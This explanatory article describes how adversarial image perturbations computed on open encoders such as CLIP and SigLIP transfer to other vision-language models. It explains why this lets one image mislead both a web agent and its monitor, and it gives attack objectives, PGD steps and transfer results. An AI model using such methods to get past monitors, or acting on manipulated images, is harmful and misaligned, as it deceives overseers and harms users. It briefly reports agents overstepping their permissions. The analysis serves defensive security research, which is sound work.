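# Adversarial images that transfer between vision-language models through shared vision encoders, and what this means for monitors

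## How an agent and its monitor come to see the same image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text or actions. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about scanned documents. Developers also use them to build agents, which are programs that receive a picture of a computer screen, choose where to click or what to type, and repeat until the task ends. Much of what appears on the screen comes from strangers, such as sellers and advertisers, so developers often pair the agent with a monitor, a model that watches the agent's inputs or actions and can raise an alarm or block them.

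An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image that makes a model misread it. To a person, the altered image usually looks the same as the original. The phenomenon predates VLMs. In 2014, according to NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, researchers changed a set of photographs by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier then labelled every one an ostrich. A perturbation computed on one model can also work on others, which researchers call transfer. Transfer matters for monitoring because an agent and its monitor may receive the same image, and a perturbation that misleads one may also mislead the other.

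### From pixels to a click

An agent works in a loop. In OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*, the model receives a screenshot and returns actions such as clicks, typing or scrolling. The developer's software carries them out and sends back a new screenshot, until the model returns no more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* follows the same pattern. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI now recommends that the model write short scripts instead of issuing separate clicks, but the model still uses screenshots to check the screen.

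In one turn of that loop, the screenshot shows a web shop with a grid of coffee machines, and the user has asked for the cheapest. The screenshot is a table of numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The VLM's vision encoder turns this table into vectors that the language model can use. It cuts the picture into small square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that can update each list using all the others. PaliGemma 2, an open Google model that NVIDIA uses as its worked example, has an encoder named SigLIP. In the version NVIDIA ran, SigLIP takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns 256 vectors, one for each patch in a 16-by-16 grid.

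A projector converts these vectors from the encoder's own format into the format of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model processes text. The projector can be very simple. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes the one in LLaVA, another open VLM, as a linear layer. The language model then receives image tokens and text tokens as one sequence. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next, and builds its answer from the likely ones. For example, when NVIDIA gave PaliGemma 2 a picture of a red traffic light with the question "should I stop or go?", the model answered "stop".

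The language model never works with the pixels themselves, only with the vectors the encoder returns. If those vectors fit a green light, the language model has no other information about the image. Malik and colleagues found that perturbations do most of their damage at the encoder, even when the attacker computes them through the whole VLM. They restored much of the model's performance by applying strong random transformations to the image just before it entered the encoder.

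*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li et al., 2026) describes the further steps a browser agent takes before it acts on a page. The agent's software first pairs the screenshot with a list of elements the model could select, each labelled, for example with a number. The model writes a free-form reply that recommends an action, such as clicking element 21, and gives a reason. A parser keeps the command and discards the reason, and the software then finds element 21 and clicks it. Some agents also pass text from the page's code to the model, so information such as a price can reach the language model without going through the vision encoder. On pages full of pictures, though, the model still relies on the screenshot to tell the elements apart.

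### How an encoder learns from captions

Most of the encoders that matter here learned from pictures with captions. OpenAI released the best-known family, CLIP, in 2021, after training it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each assigns its input an embedding: a vector that stands for the image or the text. Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. The two networks embed all N images and all N captions, and the training program computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image i and every caption j, as the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It then adjusts both networks to reduce the loss

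$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

together with the same expression with images and captions swapped. The temperature τ is a learned number that sets how sharply the loss separates near misses from matches. The fraction is large when an image lies closer to its own caption than to the other N − 1 captions in the batch, so each image has to pick its caption out of a line-up. Researchers call this contrastive training.

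Google's SigLIP, from 2023, is trained to classify every combination of image and caption in a batch as a match or not, whereas CLIP is trained to pick the matching caption from the batch. SigLIP's loss adds up the terms $-\log \sigma(z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b))$, where σ is the logistic function, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image i and caption j, $z_{ij}$ is +1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and t and b are learned numbers. Since no term depends on the rest of the batch, the computation is easier to spread over many chips. The resulting embeddings are much like CLIP's. Pictures of espresso machines end up near the words "an espresso machine", and near each other, although nobody labelled them. Neither loss penalizes large changes in the embedding when a few pixels change slightly.

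Such an encoder is convenient for building a VLM because its vectors already capture the things people mention in captions, which a language model has to talk about. LLaVA's developers use a ready-made encoder, so they do not need to train one on hundreds of millions of pictures. They first train the projector on image-text pairs to fit the encoder's output to the language model, then tune the projector and language model together on examples of instructions. Malik and colleagues have some evidence that the caption training itself matters. They took several encoders that other researchers had hardened against perturbations and fitted a linear map from each one's output to CLIP's embeddings. Large encoders with CLIP-style training on web data kept a strong CLIP-like ability to recognise objects from text labels. Smaller ones trained only on ImageNet, a labelled photo collection, kept much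 less of it, though the two groups differ in size and data as well as in the use of captions.

Reusing vision encoders makes VLMs easier to attack. Anyone can download the weights of CLIP and SigLIP for free and compute a perturbation on them, and many VLMs contain the same or a related encoder.

### The merchant's photo

In the web shop example, a merchant wants the agent to buy an expensive coffee machine even though the user asked for the cheapest. Qian and Kang (*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, 2026) built 200 scenarios like this around Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each with one expensive and one cheap item. The merchant controls only the photo of the expensive item.

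The perturbation budget ε limits how far any pixel value may move. If δ is the change to the image, the condition is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which limits the largest single change but not the number of pixels changed. Qian and Kang set ε to 8/255, so no colour value moves by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Random noise of that magnitude had little effect. One phone agent picked the expensive item in 4% of scenarios with the clean photo, 7% with the noise, and 82% with the computed perturbation.

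That 82% comes from a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the weights of the model under attack and can calculate how each pixel influences the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, but can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model, and try the image on the victim, a different model. By attacking an ensemble of several surrogates at once with a single perturbation, Qian and Kang got GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model from 2024, to choose the expensive item in 41% of scenarios. Both percentages come from a setting that favours the attacker, because the agent makes only one choice between two items and the attacker knows in advance where the target is on the screen. An attacker can also query a black-box victim repeatedly and adjust the image based on its answers. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes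 these query-based attacks from transfer-based ones, which need no contact with the victim while the attacker computes the image.

Attacks differ in aim as well. An untargeted attack accepts any misreading, and a targeted attack aims at one chosen misreading. Malik and colleagues write the two as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,p,\,y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,p,\,y^{\text{tgt}})$$

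where x is the image, p the text prompt, y the correct answer and $y^{\text{tgt}}$ the attacker's chosen answer. The loss L is high when the model is unlikely to produce the answer in question. NVIDIA's traffic light shows the targeted kind. Early in the computation PaliGemma 2 still scored "stop" at 13.1 and "go" at 11.8; by the end the scores were 5.6 and 13.7, and the model answered "go" to a red light. With the same method NVIDIA also got the answer "eject", a word that the designer of a stop-or-go system may never have planned for. The chosen misreading can be another picture, too. Nie and colleagues perturbed one image so that six commercial models described a market scene that was not in it.

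Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked images or tasks on which the attacker's aim is met. An ASR means little without the criterion for success. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) let the attacker change one product image, less than 5% of the pixels on the page, with a budget about twice that of Qian and Kang. They counted a success when the web agent carried out the attacker's goal, and reached an ASR of up to 67%. Their 200 tasks were ones that an agent could solve without interference, and each run began on the page with the altered image so that the agent would encounter it. Han and colleagues later tried this attack and another on their own set of agents and web pages, counting only the action that the browser executed. Neither attack averaged above 17.4%. Their own attack averaged 91.9%,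 but they had the agent's code and model weights while they prepared the image. Agents, pages and access all differ between these studies, so the percentages do not measure one common weakness.

In all of these cases, the user is honest and the model is still trying to do what the user asked, but it has the facts wrong. An image jailbreak, by contrast, is an image computed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Malik and colleagues test jailbreaks by pairing a perturbed image with a harmful text prompt and measuring how much toxic text the model produces. The mathematics of the two attacks is nearly the same, but the evidence they leave is quite different. A successful jailbreak produces harmful text that a monitor can read, whereas the merchant's photo produces a click on a coffee machine, which is the kind of action the user wanted.

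People also easily confuse both with prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or writes them into an image. A perturbed product photo contains no instructions.

### What a monitor receives

The most direct option is to give the monitor the same screenshot as the agent. OpenAI (2025) did this for Operator, its browser agent. A prompt injection monitor checks the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it detects anything suspicious. OpenAI described this monitor as the primary layer of defence against prompt injection. Without it, the agent's model was susceptible to 20% of the attacks in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI did not name the model behind the monitor, so outsiders cannot tell whether the monitor and agent share an encoder.

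Anthropic runs classifiers over whatever its computer use tool returns, including screenshots. A classifier that flags a possible injection lets the agent continue but steers it to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says the classifiers for its browser extension look for commands planted in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements, among other places. With improved safeguards, an adaptive attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, fell from 8.0% to 1.4%. This large gain against prompt injection does not extend to the merchant's photo, because the attacker in that test combined known injection techniques and the photo contains no command to detect.

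A monitor can also work from the agent's written description of the screen or from its answer. Guard models, which are monitors trained to label content as safe or unsafe, come close to this when they judge a reply. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard from Meta that can classify either a user's prompt with its image or the written response. When it classifies a response, it still receives the image but relies mainly on the text. Meta built it by further training Llama 3.2-Vision, an open VLM that a developer might well be using for the agent.

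How much an agent's description reveals to a monitor depends on how the agent went wrong. In 45% of the explanations Qian and Kang read from successful attacks, the agent acknowledged the high price but justified it, for instance by calling a $499 machine the basic option. A monitor that reads this alongside the instruction to "buy the cheapest" has a fair chance of flagging the error. In another 25%, the agent attached a neighbouring item's price to the expensive machine. The description then matches what the agent perceived and is consistent but false, so a monitor without the picture can't detect the mistake. Qian and Kang warn that the explanations may be rationalisations after the fact, so these percentages are rough.

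The remaining option is to give the monitor only the action log, without the picture or a description of it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a monitor of this type in its auto mode, which replaces most requests for the user's permission. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this monitor is a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results of those calls because hostile content enters through them, and removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The complete classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic has since turned auto mode on by default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans,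 according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Google's Chrome browser has a comparable component for web agents, which *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls the "User Alignment Critic". It receives only metadata about each proposed action and vetoes actions that do not serve the user's goal. Web content, including a perturbed image, cannot reach it directly. Chrome also uses a separate classifier to check every page the agent visits for prompt injection, and the agent tries to get the user's permission before it completes a purchase.

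Keeping the page away from the monitor protects it from adversarial images, but also removes information it needs to check the agent's actions. Anthropic concedes that its classifier cannot distinguish a job number the agent found in a query result from one it made up. Even more is missing in the web shop example, where the user asked for the cheapest coffee machine and the log shows a click on element 21, which is a coffee machine. The log looks correct to anyone who doesn't know the prices.

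A monitor generally has to look at the page to check the prices, so its input also includes the merchant's photo. Wu and colleagues found that adding a model to evaluate the agent's work lowered the attack success rate when the attacker didn't target the evaluator, but raised it above the rate for the agent alone when the attacker targeted both. The monitor may use the same encoder as the agent, or one trained in a similar way on similar captions, so the same altered image could mislead both.

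## How a perturbation is computed on an open encoder

An attacker who wants to mislead both an agent and its monitor usually has neither model's weights, but can download CLIP. To compute a perturbation on CLIP, the attacker needs a score for how close an image is to the intended misreading and a method for changing pixels to raise that score. The attacker gets the score by choosing a picture of what they want the model to report and measuring how close the altered image's CLIP embedding is to that picture's embedding.

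### The objective

In an example from *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026), the original image x shows a military tank and the attacker wants the model to describe an ambulance. Let $x_{\text{tgt}}$ be a picture of an ambulance and f(x) the embedding that the encoder assigns to x. Most attacks of this kind compare two embeddings u and v by the same cosine similarity as CLIP's training, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In its general form, the attacker's problem is

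$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_{\text{tgt}})\big) \;-\; \lambda \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

The first term draws the altered image's embedding toward the ambulance. The second pushes it away from the tank, with a weight λ that the attacker chooses. Many published attacks omit the second term (λ = 0). The condition under "max" is the perturbation budget. Zini and colleagues apply the same idea but minimize the squared difference between the two embeddings instead of maximizing the cosine.

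The target can also be a caption. The attacker then replaces $f(x_{\text{tgt}})$ with the embedding of a sentence such as "a photo of an ambulance".

This formula doesn't include a language model or a prompt, although attacks on whole VLMs need both. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) computed perturbations through every part of OpenFlamingo, an open VLM, to raise the probability of a caption whose exact words they had chosen. With pixel changes of at most 1/255, the model's output contained the exact sentence "Please reset your password" for 52% of the images. An attacker who works on the encoder alone can't control the wording this way, because the language model generates its own description of the false content.

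In return, the computation gets much smaller. The encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open VLMs that Zini and colleagues attacked, and it holds 0.9% in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. The attacker can also compute the image without knowing what question a user or a monitor will ask about it, and can try it on any model whose encoder might respond as the surrogate's does.

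### Projected gradient descent

To raise the score, the attacker calculates its gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when each pixel value increases slightly. The attacker does this with backpropagation, the same method used in training to calculate how each weight affects the loss. The attack changes the image and keeps the weights fixed.

If S(x) stands for the score of an image, one step of projected gradient descent is

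$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla S(x^{t}))\big)$$

The function sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount α, in whichever direction raises the score. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then enforces the budget. With ε at 8/255, a pixel value that started at 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and if a step takes it to 130, the projection sets it back to 128. The attacker recalculates the gradient and repeats. (The method is called "descent" because researchers usually write it for a loss that should fall, and raising S is the same as lowering −S.)

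The method grew out of a single-step attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value by the full budget at once, following the sign of the gradient at the original image. This works surprisingly often, but the gradient is reliable only very close to that image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that as perturbations grow, the effective ones align less with that first gradient, which is a reason to take small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

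Mądry and colleagues also ran the method from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, on small classifiers of digits and photographs. The runs ended with nearly the same loss, but the perturbations they found were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and at nearly right angles to each other. If encoders behave similarly, a great many perturbations work about equally well on a given surrogate, and there is no reason to expect all of them to work on another model. Most later attacks can be understood as ways of choosing among these perturbations.

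For an untargeted attack, the attacker drops the target and minimizes the similarity to the original:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

At δ = 0 the similarity is exactly 1, its maximum, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction to move in. Zini and colleagues use a squared difference, which has the same problem, so they add a tiny amount of random noise before the first step.

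Pushing an embedding away from its original position is easier than moving it to a chosen one. At the smallest budget Zini and colleagues tried, their untargeted attack succeeded on at least 93% of images for all four VLMs, while the targeted one succeeded on between 2% and 41%. The untargeted attack had a less strict criterion for success, since another language model only had to judge that the new description differed from the old one. The targeted attack had to make one random photograph pass for another, such as a dog in a meadow for a bedside lamp.

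Schlarmann and Hein found a similar gap when they attacked the whole model. A standard caption-quality score fell from 74 to 39 between the first and tenth steps of the untargeted attack. After ten steps of the targeted attack, the model had not produced the chosen caption for any image.

### Why invisible changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain how a change too small to notice can move an embedding so far. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results.

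An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 input values. Suppose that they run from 0 to 1 and that every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative. With ε at 16/255, or about 0.063, changing one input value by the full budget shifts the output by about 0.00006. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, so that all the shifts point the same way. With n inputs and weights of size m, the total is

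$$\varepsilon\, m\, n = 0.0627 \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 9.4$$

If the signs are random instead, most of the shifts cancel. Their sum is zero on average, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

$$\varepsilon\, m \sqrt{n} \approx 0.024$$

The two images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but the coordinated change moves the output 388 times as far as the random one typically does. The gap widens with resolution. At 448 by 448 pixels, which gives four times as many inputs, the coordinated shift quadruples to about 38 while the random one doubles to 0.049. This fits the weak effect that random noise had on Qian and Kang's phone agent.

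Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the full range, following the signs of the weights. Training on noisy images doesn't help much. A more complex digit classifier trained with random noise still misread at least 86% of images with computed perturbations. They point out that this kind of noise has, on average, no effect along any particular direction.

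Although a vision encoder is not linear, Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks come close because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. To the extent that an encoder behaves linearly around an image, the same arithmetic applies to the cosine similarity to a fixed target, because this similarity is a single number, like the linear model's output.

This is one of several accounts. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) also lists the views that adversarial images lie in rare pockets of the space of possible images, and that models rely on features that predict the label well but break under small changes. The linear example doesn't show which account is correct, but it does show that a tight limit on each pixel still allows a large total change across the image.

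### From one encoder to many

The encoder objective for VLMs goes back to 2023, when Zhao, Pang and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP and BLIP, another open image-text model, and tested them on six open VLMs (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*). They compared using a caption as the target with using an image generated from that caption.

On one CLIP encoder, an unrelated photograph had a similarity of 0.142 to the target caption, and a picture generated from the caption scored 0.313. Perturbing the photograph to match the caption raised its similarity to 0.570, while perturbing it to match the generated picture raised it to only 0.302. On the other VLMs, however, the picture targets moved the models' answers closer to the intended caption than the caption targets did. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the caption-targeted perturbation overfit, meaning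 that it exploited peculiarities in how the surrogate matches images to text. The 0.570 score is probably an example of this, because it is far higher than the score of a picture made from the caption.

Later the same year, *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* reported that images computed on open surrogates misled Google's commercial chatbot 22% of the time. Researchers have since mostly tried to reduce overfitting to the surrogate.

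**Several surrogates.** The most common remedy is to attack an ensemble. With M surrogate encoders $f_1, \dots, f_M$, the attacker maximizes the average

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{\text{tgt}})\big)$$

Each encoder's score compares the altered image with that encoder's own embedding of the target, so differences in vector length between encoders don't matter. A hypothetical perturbation that scores 0.9 on one encoder and 0.2 and 0.1 on two others averages 0.4, which is lower than the average for one that scores 0.5 on all three. A perturbation that works on several encoders is more likely to rely on something they have in common, which an unseen encoder may share.

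Another reason is that a large enough set of surrogates may contain the victim, as *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) notes in its study of malicious images planted in document collections that VLMs search. The attack then doesn't need to transfer. A developer who builds an agent or a monitor on a popular open encoder should expect that encoder to be in the set.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a further benefit from mixing encoders that cut images into patches of different sizes. Perturbations computed on small-patch encoders had finer detail, and those from large-patch encoders preserved overall structure better. The paper's attack, M-Attack, lost about 40% of its success without the ensemble.

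**Random crops.** Li and colleagues began with attacks that had failed on commercial models. The perturbations looked much like uniform noise. The models often detected something unusual without reporting the target. Depending on the attack and the model, 6% to 76% of the descriptions used vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

At each step, M-Attack cuts out a random part of the altered image, enlarges it to full size, and raises the similarity between that crop and the target, rather than matching the whole image at once. If a pattern depends on exact pixel positions, one crop strengthens it and the next weakens it. Successive crops overlap, mostly near the centre, so features of the target build up there, while the areas that differ between crops add new detail.

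Matching the whole image instead of crops produced the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the victims, so the score the attacker sees is a poor guide to transfer. Li and colleagues also replaced the crops with other random changes. Rotating or shifting the image, which also cuts off parts of it, worked fairly well, but altering its colours did not. This supports their explanation that local matching matters more than random variation.

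An attack can also match local features inside the encoder. CLIP's embedding summarizes the whole image in one vector, so an attack that controls only this vector leaves the patch vectors that the language model receives largely unconstrained. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier attacks and adds a term for local features. Its attack groups these features into clusters and pairs the altered image's clusters with the target's by optimal transport, a method for finding the matching between two collections with the smallest total mismatch. Some clusters have no good counterpart, for example when the target contains an object that nothing in the original resembles. The attack loosens the matching for these clusters, because forcing a bad pair would pull the perturbation in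 an unreliable direction.

**One perturbation for all images.** The attacks so far compute a new δ for each image. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) look for a single δ that works on any image, which researchers call a universal perturbation. The untargeted version minimizes the average similarity over a collection D of ordinary images:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x)\big)$$

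The same δ has to work on a street scene and a plate of food, so it cannot depend on the details of either. The attacker can then add it to new images without further computation. To make δ work across models as well, Huang and colleagues draw their surrogates from a pool of up to 64 CLIP-type encoders. Each step uses only a few of them, favoring those that δ currently misleads least.

They credit this preference for much of the method's success, but their results suggest that the pool matters more. They measured the share of their classification accuracy that nine encoders outside the pool lost. The loss was 48% with a single surrogate and 69% with a pool of 16. Choosing surrogates at random from the same 16 still gave 67%. Enlarging the pool to 64 raised the loss to 76%, so adding encoders still helped, but with diminishing returns.

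Zhao and colleagues amplified their perturbations tenfold and found no trace of the target in them. Many universal perturbations, however, resemble buildings mixed with fragments of nonsense text, even though they are computed without a target. CLIP encoders match them to unrelated things such as cheese. The structures become clearer as the pool grows and the attack gets stronger. Li and colleagues also found that M-Attack's perturbations contained more recognisable detail than those of earlier attacks. A perturbation that transfers well may therefore be less like noise than the word "perturbation" suggests, though both observations are correlations.

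**Late layers.** All of these objectives use an encoder's final output, because CLIP's training aligns images with captions there. Nie and colleagues question that choice with their O-Attack. They compared the last five layers of two CLIP encoders with each other, with the text networks and with two open VLMs. Some earlier layers matched captions, or the VLMs' own layers, at least as well as the final one. An attacker who uses only the final layer may fit the perturbation to the surrogate's last few calculations, which other models may not share.

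O-Attack raises the perturbed image's similarity to the target image across a block of late layers. It also moves the perturbed image toward captions of the target and away from captions of the original, which is the general objective with text in both terms. Nie and colleagues leave out early layers because images and captions do not correspond there yet, so matching the two there would only add noise.

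O-Attack uses two more techniques for the same purpose. It switches off random parts of the surrogates during the computation, so the perturbation cannot rely on any one part. It also maximizes μ minus a multiple of σ², where μ is the average of the similarities across surrogates and crops and σ² is their variance. Scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have the same average as three scores of 0.5, but the three equal scores give a higher value because their variance is zero.

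The late layers account for only part of O-Attack's improvement over M-Attack. On six commercial models, M-Attack averaged a 40% success rate with the same three surrogates. O-Attack reached 60% with the agreement term alone, 71% once Nie and colleagues added the late layers and captions, and 81% with the random switching as well. The agreement term may not explain all of the gain from 40% to 60%, because O-Attack also compares several crops at each step where M-Attack compares one, and using fewer crops lowered its success.

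## Transfer between models with the same or a related encoder

O-Attack and M-Attack use ensembles and random crops because they are designed for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's encoder. For open VLMs, the attacker often does know, because developers publish the encoder's name. How well a perturbation then transfers depends largely on how closely the surrogate's encoder is related to the victim's.

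### Degrees of kinship

LLaVA's developers keep the encoder's weights frozen while they train the rest of the model. Two VLMs built this way from the same downloaded encoder have identical encoder weights. If a developer trains the encoder further, its weights change, but it still shares a starting point with the downloaded version. CLIP and SigLIP are less closely related, since they were trained on similar data in a similar way but share no weights. Some VLMs use an encoder with no known link to CLIP.

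The table groups open VLMs by encoder. It is based mostly on the model lists in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) and *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025). ViT-L/14 is a large CLIP encoder that cuts images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

| Vision encoder | VLMs that use it | Link to OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 |
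|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LLaVA, LLaVA-1.5, OpenFlamingo | Same encoder |
| FARE, TeCoA | Research versions of LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo | CLIP's weights, trained further on perturbed images |
| EVA-CLIP | InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 | Similar training, different weights |
| SigLIP | PaliGemma 2 | Similar training, different weights |
| CLIP ViT-bigG, adapted | Qwen-VL | Similar training, larger network, changed further for this VLM |
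| mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | mPLUG-Owl2 | Adapted for this VLM |
| Qwen2.5-VL's encoder | Qwen2.5-VL | None known; its developers trained it from scratch |

CLIP ViT-L/14 exists in versions for 224-pixel and 336-pixel images, so a claim that two models use the same encoder needs checking. Kim and colleagues treat the two versions as different encoders and compute a separate perturbation for each.

A guard model inherits the encoder of the VLM it was built from. Meta derived Llama Guard 3 Vision from Llama 3.2-Vision, so the guard starts with the same encoder as an agent built on that VLM. The two encoders remain identical if neither developer's training changed them.

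### Identical encoders, different language models

InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use the EVA-CLIP encoder but have different language models, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA 2-7B. Kim and colleagues computed one universal perturbation on EVA-CLIP, using 200,000 photographs and a budget of 16/255, and added it to 5,000 other photographs. They counted the attack as successful when a model's captions for the clean and perturbed images differed enough in meaning. It succeeded on 97% of images with InstructBLIP and 93% with MiniGPT-4. As a baseline, they asked each model twice about the same clean image, and the two captions differed that much in 2% of cases for InstructBLIP and 14% for MiniGPT-4.

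For comparison, they turned three older attacks on encoders into universal perturbations. One succeeded on 83% of InstructBLIP's captions and 84% of MiniGPT-4's. The other two succeeded on about 23% of InstructBLIP's and 25% of MiniGPT-4's. So each attack, weak or strong, had similar success rates on the two VLMs, which share an encoder. The rates differed more when the models had to name the main object in a word or phrase. At the stricter of two thresholds for that task, the strongest attack succeeded on 82% of images with InstructBLIP and 63% with MiniGPT-4.

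The older attacks were weaker because they targeted the encoder's final output. Kim and colleagues looked for a better target inside the encoder's attention layers, where each patch collects information from the others. An attention layer computes a "value" vector $v_j$ for every patch j and gives patch i the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, where the weights $a_{ij}$ express how relevant patch j is to patch i. The attack changes the values in a set of layers L as much as possible, over a collection D of ordinary images:

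$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{|D|\,|L|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{l \in L} \Big(1 - \cos\big(V_l(x+\delta),\, V_l(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $V_l(x)$ contains the value vectors of layer l. In LLaVA-1.5, a perturbation aimed at the middle layers changed the model's answer for 94% of images, compared with 36% for the late layers and 22% for all layers together. Kim and colleagues suggest that the middle layers combine information from across the image, so errors introduced there spread coherently, and that the more robust layers dilute an attack on all layers. O-Attack uses late layers because it has to produce a chosen misreading on an unknown encoder, whereas Kim and colleagues only had to make the answer wrong on an encoder they had access to.

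LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 are a less demanding test of transfer, because the versions that Kim and colleagues used for question answering have the same CLIP encoder and the same kind of language model, Vicuna-13B. A single perturbation lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on a standard set of questions about photographs from 80 to 0.3, and LLaVA's from 57 to 2. Even a model that ignored the picture would get some yes-or-no questions right, so scores this low are a sign that the models were not just misreading it. Both frequently produced repetitive or meaningless phrases instead of an answer. An agent in that state would probably stop working rather than make a specific mistake such as buying the wrong coffee machine, and the same failure in a monitor might be easy to notice.

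Identical encoders must also receive the same image for the result to carry over. When Kim and colleagues saved the perturbed images as lightly compressed JPEG files, the success rate on captions fell from 83% to 32% for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 97% to 79% for InstructBLIP and from 93% to 81% for MiniGPT-4. If an agent's software sends the monitor a compressed copy of the screenshot, a shared encoder matters somewhat less, and how much less depends on the encoder.

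Mei and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image, again using only the encoder. Their VEAttack minimizes the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed patch vectors that the language model receives. They used CLIP ViT-L/14 as the encoder and tested the images on three VLMs. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions people wrote for the same image.

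With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the score fell from 80 to 4 for OpenFlamingo, from 116 to 7 for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, and from 119 to 7 for the 13-billion-parameter version. Besides having a different language model, OpenFlamingo takes in image information through extra attention layers, whereas LLaVA uses a projector to place image tokens in the text sequence. This design difference had no visible effect on the attack.

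Mei and colleagues also explain why a linear projector can't filter out the change. Let z be the matrix of patch vectors and W the projector's weights, so that the language model receives zW. A change Δz in the encoder's output then reaches the language model as ΔzW, and

$$\|\Delta z\, W\|_F \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\, \|\Delta z\|_F$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the length of the matrix written out as one long vector. The smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, is the least that W stretches any vector. Mei and colleagues measured it at about 0.6 in LLaVA-1.5, so at least about 60% of the change reaches the language model. The bound covers only the size of that change, and the language model may still respond to it in different ways. Image jailbreaks, which need a particular response, can fail to transfer even between VLMs with the same encoder.

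The effect also varied between tasks. Accuracy on questions about photographs fell by 45% on average, compared with 94% for the caption score. When answering questions, the models attended more to the words of the question and slightly less to the image tokens than when writing captions. They may also have guessed some of the answers. The damage to a monitor's captions is therefore an unreliable guide to how often it would answer a specific question about the screen incorrectly.

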